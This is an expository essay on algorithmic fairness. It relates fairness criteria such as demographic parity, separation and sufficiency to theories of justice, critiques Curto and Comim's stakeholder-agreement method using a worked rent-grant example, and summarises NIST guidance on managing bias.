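Some unfairness also depends on how many organisations use the same model. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, almost nobody will be rejected by all ten. If they all use the same model in the same way, all ten could reject the same 10%. Testing each employer's system separately would not reveal this, which is one reason Raman and colleagues want suppliers to disclose who uses their models.

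## Choosing a fairness criterion from a theory of justice

Even when a developer knows exactly how people will use a system, someone still has to choose which fairness criterion it should meet. One way is to start from a theory of justice, an account of how a society should share benefits and burdens, and work out which criterion follows from it.

### One place on a training scheme

Suppose a city runs a job-training scheme and uses a model to predict how much training would raise each applicant's earnings. Three people want the last place:

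| | Yearly earnings without training | With training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | $10,000 | $12,000 | $2,000 (20%) |
| Omar | $15,000 | $23,000 | $8,000 (53%) |
| Tom | $25,000 | $37,000 | $12,000 (48%) |

A city that wanted the largest total gain would choose Tom. Most theories of justice also consider who gains and why some people start with less.

Buijsman (2023), in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, applies the theory of the philosopher John Rawls, which has two principles. The first guarantees everyone the same basic liberties, and it rarely bears on a model like this one. The second has two parts:

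- Fair equality of opportunity means that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever family they were born into. If Tom's predicted gain is larger than Omar's only because his parents could afford a better school, the city should not prefer Tom for that reason.
- The difference principle permits inequalities only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. Rawls gave it lower priority, so the city would first discard any rule that violates fair equality of opportunity.

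The difference principle can favour giving the training place to Tom, even though Rosa earns the least. If taxes and benefits pass a quarter of anyone's gain on to Rosa, she receives $3,000 when Tom gets the place, which is more than she would gain from the training herself.

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more when the person receiving it is worse off, but they also care about how large the benefit is. If the city counts equal percentage gains as equally valuable, Omar has the strongest claim. Rosa would get the place only if the city gave her much greater priority.

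Luck egalitarians object to inequalities that people are not responsible for, so they would want to know why each applicant earns so little. If Omar could earn $30,000 but prefers to work half the week, and illness has kept Rosa from working, they would consider Omar's claim weaker. The city's records may not show the reasons for an applicant's low income.

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued in 1990 that no decision-maker can weigh such claims impartially, because nobody can set aside every particular point of view. She argued that institutions which claim to do so tend to treat the outlook of privileged groups as neutral. She also thought justice concerns more than who gets what. In this case, she might object that officials decided on their own to measure success by earnings, when applicants might care more about hours that fit around childcare.

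*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) describes a similar argument by Kasirzadeh, who draws on Young to argue that fairness criteria miss structural injustice because they reduce fairness to a single measure and ignore power. There is some evidence that people care about more than distribution. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026) reports on workshops with staff at Kiva, a nonprofit that arranges small loans, where people raised some fairness concerns that comparing what different groups received did not cover.

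### When groups should be selected at equal rates

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, examine the moral case for demographic parity, under which the city would accept the same percentage of applicants from each group. They distinguish the potential people are born with, the abilities they develop, and the evidence of those abilities that a decision-maker sees. "Life's bias" is their term for whatever leads people with equal potential to develop different abilities, such as differences in school quality. In measurement bias, the evidence misrepresents people's abilities, as when a test underrates one group.

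This suggests enforcing parity if and only if the groups have equal potential and either measurement bias or unjust life's bias caused the difference between them. For example, if applicants from poor districts do worse on the scheme's entrance test only because they went to underfunded schools, the city should admit them at the same rate as other applicants.

Theories of justice differ over when life's bias is unjust. Luck egalitarians object to inequalities that come from natural talent, while Rawls accepted such inequalities if they did not depend on social class and benefited the least advantaged. Some philosophers think that parents who read bedtime stories to their children do nothing unjust, even if those children do better at school as a result.

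Hertweck and colleagues reject the rule because of two counterexamples. In one, discrimination forces mothers from one group to live near polluting factories, so more of their babies develop a severe disorder. A treatment during pregnancy prevents the disorder but causes monthly migraines. Doctors who relied on a perfect test would treat this group more often, which violates parity, but departing from the test's results would harm someone and help nobody.

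In the other example, rescuers send drones to a flooded city and its suburbs. Drones save more lives in the crowded city, where most of one group lives. A plan to save as many people as possible would give that group perhaps ten times the other's chance of rescue. Hertweck and colleagues think fairness calls for more equal chances, even though no injustice caused the two groups to live apart.

The medical example is convincing, but it has little bearing on the training scheme, because the patients are not competing for treatment, whereas a place for Rosa means no place for Omar. The flood example is weaker, as Hertweck and colleagues acknowledge, because more equal chances would mean more deaths. The two examples still suggest that whether parity is appropriate depends on what the decision does for each person as well as on the cause of the disparity.

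### Equality of opportunity as a formula

Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, start from a formula that economists use for equality of opportunity. "Circumstance", c, covers everything a person is not accountable for, and "effort", e, covers everything they are. Opportunities are equal if people who make the same effort have the same chances of each level of benefit, U, whatever their circumstances:

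P(U ≤ u | c, e) = P(U ≤ u | c′, e), for every u, every e and any two circumstances c and c′.

In the version called Rawlsian, effort has an absolute value. In the luck egalitarian version, effort is measured by a person's rank within their own group, because circumstances can affect how much effort people are able to show. Suppose two women, Alice and Anna, have five and three years of education, and two men, Bob and Ben, have five and seven. On the Rawlsian version, Alice and Bob should have the same job prospects. On the luck egalitarian version, Alice should have the same prospects as Ben, because each ranks first among applicants of their own sex.

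Different choices of effort and benefit produce different fairness criteria:

| Criterion | What people are accountable for | What benefits them | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The same for everyone | The prediction | Rawlsian |
| Separation | The actual outcome | The prediction | Rawlsian |
| Equal predictive values | The prediction | The actual outcome | Luck egalitarian |

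The city should use demographic parity if every applicant has an equal claim to training, and separation if only people who would otherwise stay unemployed have a claim. Heidari and colleagues warn that separation assumes people with the same recorded outcome are equally deserving, which may be false if past injustice affected the outcomes.

The law sometimes holds people accountable for a prediction, though this may seem strange. Heidari and colleagues give the example of drunk driving, which the law punishes because of the risk, whether or not the driver causes an accident.

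They conclude that separation and equal predictive values conflict because they express different moral assumptions. Usually at most one of these assumptions is acceptable in a given case, so there is often no moral reason to want both criteria.

One step in the argument is doubtful because the luck egalitarian version compares people with the same rank in their groups, while the proof compares people with the same prediction. Suppose a program selects the top 60% of one group and the top 35% of another. It selects the median member of the first group but rejects the median member of the second, although both have the same rank. Calling equal predictive values luck egalitarian is therefore questionable, but the criteria still depend on different assumptions about what people are accountable for.

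### Fair equality of chances

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, distinguish unjust outcomes from unfair procedures. Every wrongful conviction is unjust, but even a fair court will sometimes convict an innocent person. They think a court is unfair if innocent people from one socially salient group, such as a race or religion, are more likely to be convicted than innocent people from another.

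Their principle, fair equality of chances, is that equally deserving people should have the same expected benefit whatever group they belong to:

E(U | J = j, G = a) = E(U | J = j, G = b), for every j.

Here U is the benefit, G is the group, and J is whatever justifies giving some people more than others, such as need or merit. Another theory of justice has to supply J. Loi and colleagues claim that satisfying the principle is necessary for a procedure to be fair, but they don't claim that it is sufficient.

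They illustrate the conflict between criteria with 606 exam papers, half by Buddhist students and half by Muslim students. Each paper truly deserves an A or a B, but the grader makes mistakes:

| | A paper, graded A | A paper, graded B | B paper, graded A | B paper, graded B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buddhist students | 2 | 100 | 1 | 200 |
| Muslim students | 200 | 1 | 100 | 2 |

Sufficiency holds exactly, because two-thirds of the A grades and two-thirds of the B grades are correct in both groups. But a Buddhist student who writes an A paper has only a 2% chance of getting an A (2 out of 102), while a Muslim student who writes one has a 99.5% chance (200 out of 201). Even Muslim students who write B papers get an A 98% of the time.

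To apply the principle, we have to decide what benefits the students and what justifies differences between them. The natural answer is that the grade is the benefit and the quality of the paper is the justification. The formula then becomes separation, and the grader is unfair. We would get sufficiency only if the grade justified differences in the quality of the papers, which makes little sense for an exam.

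The grader could satisfy separation without making more mistakes. Suppose two-thirds of the A papers and two-thirds of the B papers in each group got the right grade. The total number of correct grades would still be 404. But 50% of the As given to Buddhist students would now be correct, compared with 80% of the As given to Muslim students. Employers who noticed this might start to discount Buddhist students' grades.

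Loi and colleagues also describe a case that calls for sufficiency. A company tells amateur drivers whether it is safe for them to race. The benefit is survival, and the company's advice justifies different risks because people who ignore a warning have less reason to complain. So among people who get the same advice, the risk of death should be the same in every group. Loi and colleagues admit that this relies on an oversimplified moral theory.

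Car insurance is a more realistic case. In *Measuring the right thing*, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) describe Baumann and Loi's argument that insurance should spread the cost of bad luck among people who face similar risks. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) likewise concludes that sufficiency is appropriate for insurance but independence and separation are not. In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, Loi and Heitz (2021) use a definition of wrongful discrimination to argue that violating sufficiency is unfair in some uses but not others.

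The principle conflicts with Hedden's claim that fairness never requires equal error rates. Loi and colleagues reply that his example compares people in different rooms, and rooms are not socially salient groups. Suppose a grader is worse at marking young students' papers, and one religion has more young students. Hedden could say the grader is not unfair to members of that religion, because their religion does not explain the errors. Loi and colleagues think the grader is unfair to them if the link between age and religion is stable. They appeal to the intuition that courts would be unfair if they convicted 30% of innocent Black men and 20% of innocent white men, even if race was not the cause. Many people would share this intuition about courts, but it is less clear that they would think the same about the grader.

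### Disagreement about justice

Each of these arguments starts from a moral view that a reasonable person could reject. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp acknowledge that Buijsman's earlier paper relies on Rawls's theory because Rawls is influential, and that it does not defend the theory against others.

One response is to use several theories at once. Loi and Christen propose scoring each model on six moral principles and weighting the scores by how likely each principle is to be true. Buijsman objects that there is no principled way to set the scores or the weights. He adds that choosing between abstract principles may be harder than deciding which mistakes matter most in a particular case.

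Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest starting with the purpose the concept of fairness serves in a given setting. Developers would choose the interpretation of fairness that best serves this purpose, then look for a way to measure it. This makes the reasoning easier to check, but people may also disagree about the purpose.

Asking the public may not produce a consistent answer either. In *Fairness trade-offs in hiring*, Burda and van Otterloo (2026) turned the principles behind common fairness criteria into statements that people could accept or reject, and showed that the criteria people favour can conflict.

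Heidari and colleagues accept that people will rarely agree on the best criterion, but reply that some criteria are still more acceptable than others. They seem right, since almost anyone who thinks that grades should reward good work would condemn the grader in the exam example, whether or not they accept Rawls's theory. A theory can therefore help rule out some criteria even if it cannot identify the best one. The people affected could then try to agree on one of the rest.

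### Theories made for whole societies

Rawls wrote about a society's main institutions, not about individual decisions by banks or employers. Buijsman argues that companies are part of society and that their decisions affect its structure, so a society cannot satisfy Rawls's principles if only its government follows them.

This is a good reason for companies to care about the principles, but it does not show that they should apply them to each decision separately. The difference principle can give the wrong answer if we apply it to one decision in isolation. In the training example, a developer who ignored taxes and benefits would give the place to Rosa, who would end up $1,000 poorer than if Tom had received it.

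It is also unclear which part of Rawls's theory applies. For hiring and education, Buijsman starts from fair equality of opportunity. Ideally, developers would check whether social class causes differences in the decisions, but they rarely know enough about causes, so he suggests demographic parity as a substitute. For loans, he uses the difference principle and favours equal false positive rates. He says healthcare could fall under either part, and the same seems true of job training.

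Fairness criteria also differ from most theories of justice in that they compare groups rather than individuals. Hertweck and colleagues (2024) argue that a theory describes the ideal distribution among individuals, and that fairness criteria test whether departures from it fall mainly on one group. Suppose six people in two groups earn €10, €20, €30, €40, €50 and €60 an hour. The lowest wage is €10 whether the groups alternate from lowest to highest wage or one group has the three lowest wages. Under a theory concerned only with the worst-off person, the two cases are equally just, but the second may be a sign of unequal opportunities.

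### How much people gain or lose

The usual criteria count decisions without weighting them by how much each one matters to the person affected. If Rosa and Omar both need training, separation gives a place for Omar the same weight as a place for Rosa, although Omar would gain four times as much.

Buijsman proposes identifying the kind of mistake that most harms the worst-off group and choosing the fairness criterion that tracks it. For loans, he thinks the right criterion is the false positive rate, the share of people unable to repay who get a loan. For medical diagnosis, it is probably the false negative rate, because missing a disease can delay treatment.

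In a study of mortgages by Zou and Khern-am nuai, a fairness method raised the number of successful Black applicants from 4,722 to 12,494, but the overall false positive rate more than quadrupled. The study did not report how many Black applicants received loans they could not afford, so it is unclear whether they ended up better or worse off as a group.

But equal false positive rates are not always best for the worst-off group. In the earlier lending example, a bank that equalises these rates as profitably as possible lends to about 53 people in the smaller group instead of 20. The group's average credit score then rises by 6 points instead of 11.4, because 13 of the new borrowers have only a 40% chance of repaying. Buijsman cites Liu and colleagues in support of equal false positive rates, but the rule they tested equalised lending among people who would repay. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp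 allow that developers could instead maximise the disadvantaged group's financial position directly, which is closer to what Rawls had in mind.

Heidari and colleagues propose a method of this kind, which maximises the average benefit to the worst-off group while keeping the model's overall error below a limit. They tested it on crime predictions for 1,994 US communities. A method that instead reduced differences in errors between groups left the disadvantaged group much worse off. But Heidari and colleagues made up the formulas for how predictions affect communities, so the test shows only that equalising errors could be harmful.

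### From a principle to a design decision

Researchers have begun to build principles of justice into programs that allocate public services, but *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) says that research on fairness in assigning unemployed people to programmes is limited.

*Data-Automated Policy Learning for Nonlinear Welfare* (2026) uses data from a large US trial of job training. Its rule offers training to people whose previous earnings were below a cut-off that depends on their education. The rule reflects the principle that, other things being equal, people with less education or lower earnings should come first. One version sets the cut-offs to minimise inequality, measured as the spread of earnings divided by their average. In the example above, giving the place to Rosa would score better on this measure than giving it to Tom. But leaving the place empty would also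 score better than giving it to Tom, since his gain would increase inequality. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality.

Giving priority to the worst off can also change how groups fare without any rule about groups. The method in *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* (2026) prioritizes people with the worst outcomes, and it assigned more treatment to Black people because they were more likely to be among them. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (2026) shows that prioritizing by need can create disparities too. If a city has 30 places and 25 of the 30 neediest people belong to one group, many people in the other group may get nothing despite needing help almost as much.

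In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) use priority to the worst off to decide how an agency should spend its money. They assume the agency aims to find as many of the worst-off people as possible. It can improve its predictions or have staff screen more applicants for need.

Suppose an agency wants to find the worst-off 20% of jobseekers and can screen 20% of them. Its model explains 25% of the variation in outcomes. The formula in the paper, which assumes that outcomes and errors follow bell curves, then gives these results:

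| | Share of the worst-off people found |
|---|---|
| Current system | 44% |
| Better model, explaining 45% of the variation | 54% |
| Same model, screening 40% of jobseekers | 69% |

Expanding screening finds more than twice as many additional people as improving the model. On these figures, the agency should expand screening unless it would cost more than about 2.4 times as much as improving the model. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues found that small improvements in prediction are most valuable when a model explains almost none of the variation or nearly all of it. Their main results also held for data on hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers, even though the data did not fit the bell-curve assumptions.

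The calculation assumes that screening someone who turns out not to need help does no harm. It also counts how many of the worst-off people the agency finds, not how much the agency helps them. Finding Rosa would count as a success even if the agency could only offer her training that raised her earnings by $2,000.

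## Treating justice as a continuing agreement with stakeholders

A theory of justice can rule out some fairness criteria, but someone still has to choose among the rest. In Curto and Comim's method, the Stakeholders' Agreement on Fairness (SAF), the people a system affects agree on what fairness means for it and revisit that agreement for as long as the system is in use. Curto and Comim think developers can manage bias but never remove it completely, so the method has no final step after which a system counts as fair.

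Curto and Comim designed their method for development teams, which had plenty of ethical guidelines but little help in applying them. They cite a finding that 79% of technology workers wanted practical resources for dealing with ethical questions. The method also has the political aim of giving vulnerable groups some power over decisions that companies usually make alone.

### Why agreement

Curto and Comim address only wrongful discrimination, which they define, following Hellman, as treatment that demeans people by denying their equal moral worth. They argue that no interpretation of fairness fits every system, because each depends partly on the society that produces it. A hiring program based on Rawls's theory might give priority to people from poorer areas, while one based on group identity might favour vulnerable groups directly.

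Curto and Comim's alternative draws on several philosophers. They take from Young the idea that thinking about justice begins with listening. They also share her distrust of impartiality, and call demographic parity, equalized odds and the other mathematical criteria "mechanical" interpretations of fairness. The Spanish philosopher Adela Cortina defines fairness as an agreement that people could discover through dialogue "if they were really taken into account". Curto and Comim's confidence that people can reach such agreements comes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom they read as arguing that people with different values still share the ability to reason with one another.

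Cortina also coined the word "aporophobia", meaning rejection of the poor, which was the subject of Curto's doctoral thesis. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion*, an article from IQS, the Barcelona school where she wrote the thesis, Curto found this bias in language data from Google News, Twitter and Wikipedia. In the thesis, she already proposed that developers and users share responsibility for reducing bias. This background may help explain why Curto and Comim consider the usual categories of race and gender too coarse.

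Cortina's definition concerns an agreement that people could reach if others took them seriously, whereas the method relies on the agreement that a dozen representatives actually reach in a meeting. The two may differ because some representatives may be badly informed or afraid of losing a contract. The representatives could also agree to something that wrongs someone who is absent.

It seems safer to treat an agreement as evidence that a system is fair. People often notice wrongs done to them that a developer would miss, and they have more reason to accept a rule they helped choose. The evidence is stronger when the discussion comes closer to meeting Cortina's condition.

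### From the first meeting to the design

The method has nine steps, numbered 0 to 8. To see how they work, suppose a city receives 1,000 applications a year for emergency rent grants and can afford 300. It asks a company to build a program that predicts which tenants will lose their homes without a grant.

Step 0 settles who the stakeholders are, what fairness should mean and whether to build the system. The company's development team, which should include people from several disciplines, first studies the legal, political and social setting and assesses the likely harms. It then identifies everyone the system will affect, inside and outside the company. Vulnerable groups get special attention, and Curto and Comim identify them using grounds from human rights treaties, such as sex, race, language, religion, property and birth. Members of dominant groups also take part if the system affects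 them.

Representatives of these groups then question the project's aims, including efficiency and accuracy, and explicitly agree on its fairness objectives. If they conclude that nobody needs the system, the company should not build it.

In the example, the team invites tenants, caseworkers, landlords, city officials and an association of recent migrants. Some caseworkers doubt that they need a program, since they can already see from court dates who faces eviction. The migrants' representatives reply that many landlords never go to court. The group decides to go ahead, on condition that the program only ranks applications and a caseworker decides each one. They also record a fairness objective that, among people who would lose their homes without a grant, the same share of recent migrants and of other tenants should get one.

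In step 1, the team documents what users need. It cannot satisfy every preference, so it has to justify how it ranks them. The tenants want a quick answer, a form in their own language and a full explanation of any refusal. The team puts speed first because some tenants have only two weeks before they must leave, and it writes down that reason.

The project formally starts in step 2, when the company builds a diverse team. The team members examine their own biases and record the risks of bias in the business plan. In the example, the company hires a housing adviser who once lost her home. The team lists the risk that court records miss informal evictions, and sets aside money to phone past applicants.

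In step 3, stakeholders join the design team, and their experiences of exclusion help to define the problem. One tenant says her landlord changed the locks while she was out. No court heard the case, so a program trained on court-ordered evictions would have been trained to classify her as safe. The team therefore changes the program to predict the loss of a home for any reason within three months. Comparing error rates would not have revealed this mistake, because a prediction of "safe" would have matched the court records and been counted as correct.

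### Data, model and testing

In step 4, which concerns the data, Curto and Comim prefer a smaller set of good records to a larger set of poor ones. The team looks for gaps, facts that act as proxies for others, and places where human judgement has shaped the records. People who share their data should receive something of value in return.

In the example, the team replaces ten years of court files with 2,000 past applications that it can follow up by phone. Caseworkers had recorded missed appointments as a lack of commitment, but the team learns from the calls that most of the tenants who missed them worked shifts. The city offers free legal advice to tenants who let it use their records.

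Even good records may not reflect the values the stakeholders agreed on, so in step 5 the team plans algorithms to reduce bias and perhaps others to detect it. Only 150 of the 2,000 records involve informal evictions, so the team gives them extra weight in training. Curto and Comim leave the choice of technique to the developers. That choice can matter a great deal, since Elzayn and Goldin found that methods for reducing one disparity tend to increase another.

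In step 6, the team tests for each risk separately, collects users' feedback and revises the program, several times if necessary. The first version finds 72% of the other tenants in need but only 55% of the migrants in need. Caseworkers notice that it treats loans from relatives as income, which makes many migrants look safer than they are. After the team corrects this, the program finds 70% of the other tenants in need and 68% of the migrants in need.

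The team also has to study how the program and its surroundings affect each other. A tenant who gets a grant will usually keep her home. If the city later retrains the program on its own records without accounting for the grant's effect, the program could learn that people like her were never at risk.

### Launch and renewal

In step 7, the team defines indicators of how the system affects stakeholders and publishes them at launch and afterwards. Stakeholders help check the system at launch and give feedback once it is running. The city in the example publishes the average wait for a decision and the number of refused applicants in each group who lose their homes within three months.

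Step 8 is monitoring. The team repeats the process whenever it revises the system, and stakeholders can change the fairness objectives as society's views develop. Since some bias will remain, the team has to keep tracing and openly reporting it. Suppose rents rise and many pensioners start to apply. When the city retrains the program, it invites a pensioners' group, and the representatives extend the fairness objective to cover age.

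Curto and Comim advise organisations to start with a pilot project whose stakeholders are easy to identify. Their method would suit a rent program in one city better than a general-purpose language model, which affects too many people in too many ways to include them all in one agreement. A company that builds a specific product from such a model could still use the method.

### What the organisation must disclose

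Curto and Comim want the organisation to publish a minimum record of its fairness decisions, so that users can make an informed choice about whether to use the system. Their account of the steps calls for openness about at least these matters:

- the fairness objectives that stakeholders agreed on, and the trade-offs involved;
- the reasons for ranking some needs above others;
- the indicators of the system's effects, at the launch and later;
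- the biases that remain.

An applicant for a rent grant could then read that a caseworker makes the final decision, that the team put speed ahead of detailed explanations, and that the program still finds slightly fewer of the migrants in need. Curto and Comim expect agreed decisions to be easier to explain, because people have already had to give reasons for them.

Curto and Comim also cite an argument that a system people can understand is inherently fairer, because it lets them decide whether to use it. This is unconvincing where people have no choice. A tenant about to lose her home cannot afford to turn down a grant because she dislikes the system, and a defendant usually cannot stop a judge from looking at a risk score. Disclosure could still help people challenge a decision. It would also help charities, community organisations and officials monitor the system, which is another benefit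 Curto and Comim expect.

A more awkward consequence is what Curto and Comim call "distributed responsibility". Stakeholders who share in a decision also share responsibility for it, but they don't have equal control. The migrants' association agreed to an objective, while the company chose the data and wrote the program. If the program fails, the company could point to the association's signature. Curto and Comim still hold the company responsible for the values built into its technology. A published record of who made each decision would make it harder for the company to shift the blame.

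### Who takes part and who has power

Curto and Comim list about a dozen risks to their method and respond to each. One risk is that some affected people will have no representative, because companies tend to favour the stakeholders they already deal with. They respond that step 0 explicitly requires the company to include everyone with a legitimate stake, but this only repeats the requirement without explaining how a company can meet it. In the rent example, some tenants have never heard of the grants and belong to no association. The company also decides who counts as legitimate, and it may not want to invite its harshest critics.

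Curto and Comim have a similar worry about people in Africa, Latin America and other regions where few leading AI institutions are based. They reply that the method involves stakeholders from wherever an organisation uses the system. That rule is sensible, but a company that already overlooks people in those regions could also ignore it.

Powerful participants may also give little weight to what vulnerable people say, and a consultation can then make an imbalance worse. Curto and Comim want the team to discuss this risk before inviting anyone and to seek expert advice if necessary. But the team works for the company, and it carries out the first assessments, chooses the participants, ranks the users' needs and decides how to respond to feedback. An independent chair would help, and so would money for vulnerable groups to hire their own experts.

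The right to conclude that no system is needed may be stakeholders' most important power, because it could stop a harmful project before anyone has spent much on it. Curto and Comim write that stakeholders must "feel empowered" to reach this conclusion, but they do not say who would make the company comply. In the example, the city could solve this with a contract clause that withholds payment for development until the representatives have approved the project.

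Mona Sloane and her colleagues warn of "participation washing", in which a company uses consultation to disguise or even assist an illegitimate use of power. A company might hold and publicize several workshops, then build what it had always planned. *The Right to AI* (2025), which reviews nine participatory projects, notes disagreement over whether participation in AI can shift power or instead upholds existing agendas.

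Curto and Comim have a better answer to this risk than to the others. They want the organisation to publish its objectives for bias and participation and to assess them regularly. Participation counts as effective only if the system meets the agreed objectives on bias and the stakeholders judge the process a success. Outsiders could at least check the first condition, but the second is easier to manipulate because people who gave up in frustration may not fill in the survey.

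A company could also use the process as cover for something unethical or illegal. Curto and Comim say the process may question the law but cannot justify breaking it, and they call for guidelines for checking whether a company has followed the method. Until those guidelines exist, a company can claim to follow SAF with little risk that anyone will prove otherwise.

The method also takes a lot of time. If 20 representatives met for two hours at each of the nine steps, they would spend 360 hours on the first round. Curto and Comim reply that each agreement covers only one specific system and that the team will help participants. They add that 63% of technology workers want more time and resources to think about the impact of their work, and that fairness is increasingly a business need. This is evidence of what employees want, but it does not show that their employers will pay for it. Curto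 and Comim also do not say who will pay the tenants, who may lose wages to attend. If nobody pays them, the people with the least money will probably drop out first.

A more radical objection is that companies built around profit and performance cannot produce just systems. Curto and Comim respond that they seek agreements stakeholders find acceptable, not a guarantee of universally fair results. This narrower aim makes the method easier to defend, but it also means a company cannot prove its system is fair by showing that it followed the steps.

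### The demographic parity minimum

Curto and Comim recognise that stakeholders might take part in every step and still end up with a discriminatory system. They therefore require the outcome to satisfy at least demographic parity and "negative dominance", a condition they take from Wachter and colleagues. In their example, Black applicants should not make up the majority of the people an employer rejects.

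The safeguard is hard to reconcile with the rest of the method. Curto and Comim class demographic parity as a mechanical interpretation of fairness and deny that a single interpretation can fit every system, yet they apply demographic parity to every system, whatever the stakeholders have agreed. The same inconsistency appears in a preprint from four months earlier, Curto and Comim (2023), in *Fairness*, so it does not seem to be a late editing mistake.

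The rent example shows how much harm the safeguard could do. Suppose recent migrants are more likely to lose their homes, and that the program can predict perfectly who will:

| | Applicants | Would lose home without a grant | Grants based on need | Grants under demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent migrants | 400 | 180 | 180 | 120 |
| Other tenants | 600 | 120 | 120 | 180 |

If the city gives grants according to need, nobody loses their home and the system meets the stakeholders' objective. But this violates demographic parity, because 45% of migrants get a grant and 20% of other tenants do. Under parity, 30% of each group gets a grant. Sixty migrants then lose their homes, while 60 grants go to other tenants who would have kept their homes without one.

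If the city required both parity and the stakeholders' objective, the result would be even worse. With 120 grants for migrants, it could help at most two-thirds of the migrants in need. To treat the groups alike, it would also have to turn away a third of the other tenants in need. In total, 100 households would lose their homes, even though the city had enough grants to help them all.

Parity would also rule out some interpretations of fairness that Curto and Comim want stakeholders to be able to consider. For example, a hiring program that gave priority to people from poorer areas would violate parity between areas.

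The two conditions also conflict in some cases and overlap in others. Under parity, an employer rejects the same share of every group, so each group makes up the same share of rejected applicants as of all applicants. If 80% of the applicants for a nursing job are women, then 80% of those rejected will be women, which violates negative dominance. If a group makes up less than half of the applicants, parity already guarantees negative dominance, so the second condition is redundant.

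Curto and Comim still have good reason to want some safeguard, because without one a company could persuade a weak panel to approve almost anything. A safeguard that fits their theory better would treat a departure from parity as evidence of possible unfairness, as in Fleisher's account, without overriding what people had agreed. The company would have to explain the departure publicly, and the stakeholders could accept or reject the explanation. In the rent example, the city could justify the difference by pointing to the difference in need.

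### When stakeholders do not agree

The representatives of the other tenants might not accept this explanation. Demographic parity would give their members 60 more grants, and they could argue sincerely that every group should have the same chance of help. Curto and Comim expect such tensions and want the team to guide participants towards an agreement they can all accept. But they have no procedure for resolving a deadlock, such as a vote, a mediator or a deadline.

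Without a procedure for settling disagreements, the result depends on what happens by default. If the company can go ahead anyway, it has little reason to compromise. If the project stops, any group that prefers the status quo can block a change by refusing to agree. For example, landlords who want to keep informal evictions hidden could block the project.

The obvious remedies all favour someone. If all the applicants voted, the other tenants would outnumber the migrants by 600 to 400. A veto for the migrants' association would protect its members, but it would also let one small organisation stop a program that would help many people it does not represent. The city council could decide after hearing both sides, and voters could punish it for a bad decision, but many recent migrants may be unable to vote. Stakeholders would therefore do best to choose a remedy in step 0, before they know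 whom it will favour.

Habermas's point about shared reasoning gives some reason for hope, but people who can reach agreement may not do so, especially before a product launch. For example, ProPublica and Northpointe answered each other's arguments in detail and still disagreed.

Stakeholders could also agree too easily. At the first meeting, they might ask for equal error rates and equal predictive values without realising that these conflict when base rates differ. The team might not discover the problem until it tests the program in step 6. The team can then revise the program, but the method does not expressly require it to bring the representatives back to choose between their objectives. Developers could avoid much of this trouble by explaining the known conflicts in step 0, using invented figures if they do not yet have real ones.

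### Whether anyone has tried it

In 2023, Curto and Comim acknowledged that SAF had not been tested empirically. They called for case studies and for an ethics board to evaluate the method. Nobody appears to have published a trial since. A record at Ramon Llull University, where Comim works, lists three Scopus citations of Curto and Comim's paper, so few researchers seem to have built on it. Companies may have used the method without publishing the results.

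*The Right to AI* reviews a project that brought patients, clinicians and ethicists together to look for bias in medical diagnostic tools, and credits it with improving accountability despite difficulties with resources and expertise. This gives some support to the idea behind step 3, that people with direct experience can find problems that developers miss. But the project did not test the full sequence, and in particular does not show whether stakeholders could stop a project or sustain an agreement for years.

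A trial of SAF would need a comparison, such as a similar project in another city that did not use it. Otherwise its contribution would be hard to judge, because a city that volunteers for nine steps of consultation probably already cares more about fairness than most. The trial should also record which decisions changed because of what stakeholders said. In the rent example, the clearest sign that participation worked would be the new definition of losing a home, which came from one tenant's story about her locks.

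## Treating bias as a risk managed under standards and law

In Curto and Comim's method, stakeholders agree on how much bias is acceptable. A more conventional approach is to manage bias the way organisations manage fraud or faulty equipment. The organisation looks for possible sources of bias, reduces those it finds, records what it did, and decides whether it can accept the rest. The part it accepts is called residual bias, after "residual risk" in engineering and finance.

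### Why nobody promises zero

Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) set out this approach in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. They write that "it is not possible to achieve zero risk of bias" in an AI system. They do not prove this, but they support it by noting that people are often unaware of their own biases, data never represent the world perfectly, and some fairness criteria conflict.

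Taken literally, this claim is weaker than Curto and Comim's view that some bias always remains. A particular program might treat everyone fairly, but its developers could not be certain that it did.

Schwartz and colleagues divide bias into three categories:

- Systemic bias comes from the rules and habits of institutions. It can put a group at a disadvantage even if everyone is only following the rules.
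- Statistical and computational bias comes from errors in data and models, such as an unrepresentative sample.
- Human bias comes from mental shortcuts, such as trusting a computer's answer too readily.

One system can have all three kinds of bias. Suppose a hospital uses the cost of patients' past care to predict who will need extra care. African Americans have often had less access to care, which is a systemic problem. Cost is therefore a poor measure of their needs, which is a statistical problem, and the program will underestimate those needs. If a doctor then trusts the program over what a patient tells her, human bias makes the problem worse.

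Schwartz and colleagues think developers focus too much on the statistical category of bias. They describe an advertisement for careers in science and technology that was meant to reach women, but at least 20% more men than women saw it. Advertisers pay more to reach women, because women make more household purchases. The program that placed the advertisement was minimising costs, and reading its code would have revealed nothing about gender.

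### What NIST recommends at each stage

Schwartz and colleagues' lifecycle starts with a "pre-design" stage, in which an organisation decides what problem to solve and whether it needs AI at all. During design and development, the team identifies likely sources of bias and plans how to reduce them. Before release, it checks that the system stays within limits it set in advance. After release, it monitors the system and retrains or withdraws it if necessary. Testing continues throughout the lifecycle.

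The main record is a model specification, which the team should complete before release. It lists the sources of bias the team found, what they did about them, and how well that worked.

Monitoring matters partly because people use systems in ways their developers did not intend. One program was designed for the initial screening of homeless people, but several US cities used it to make full assessments of who should get housing. Its developers began to phase it out.

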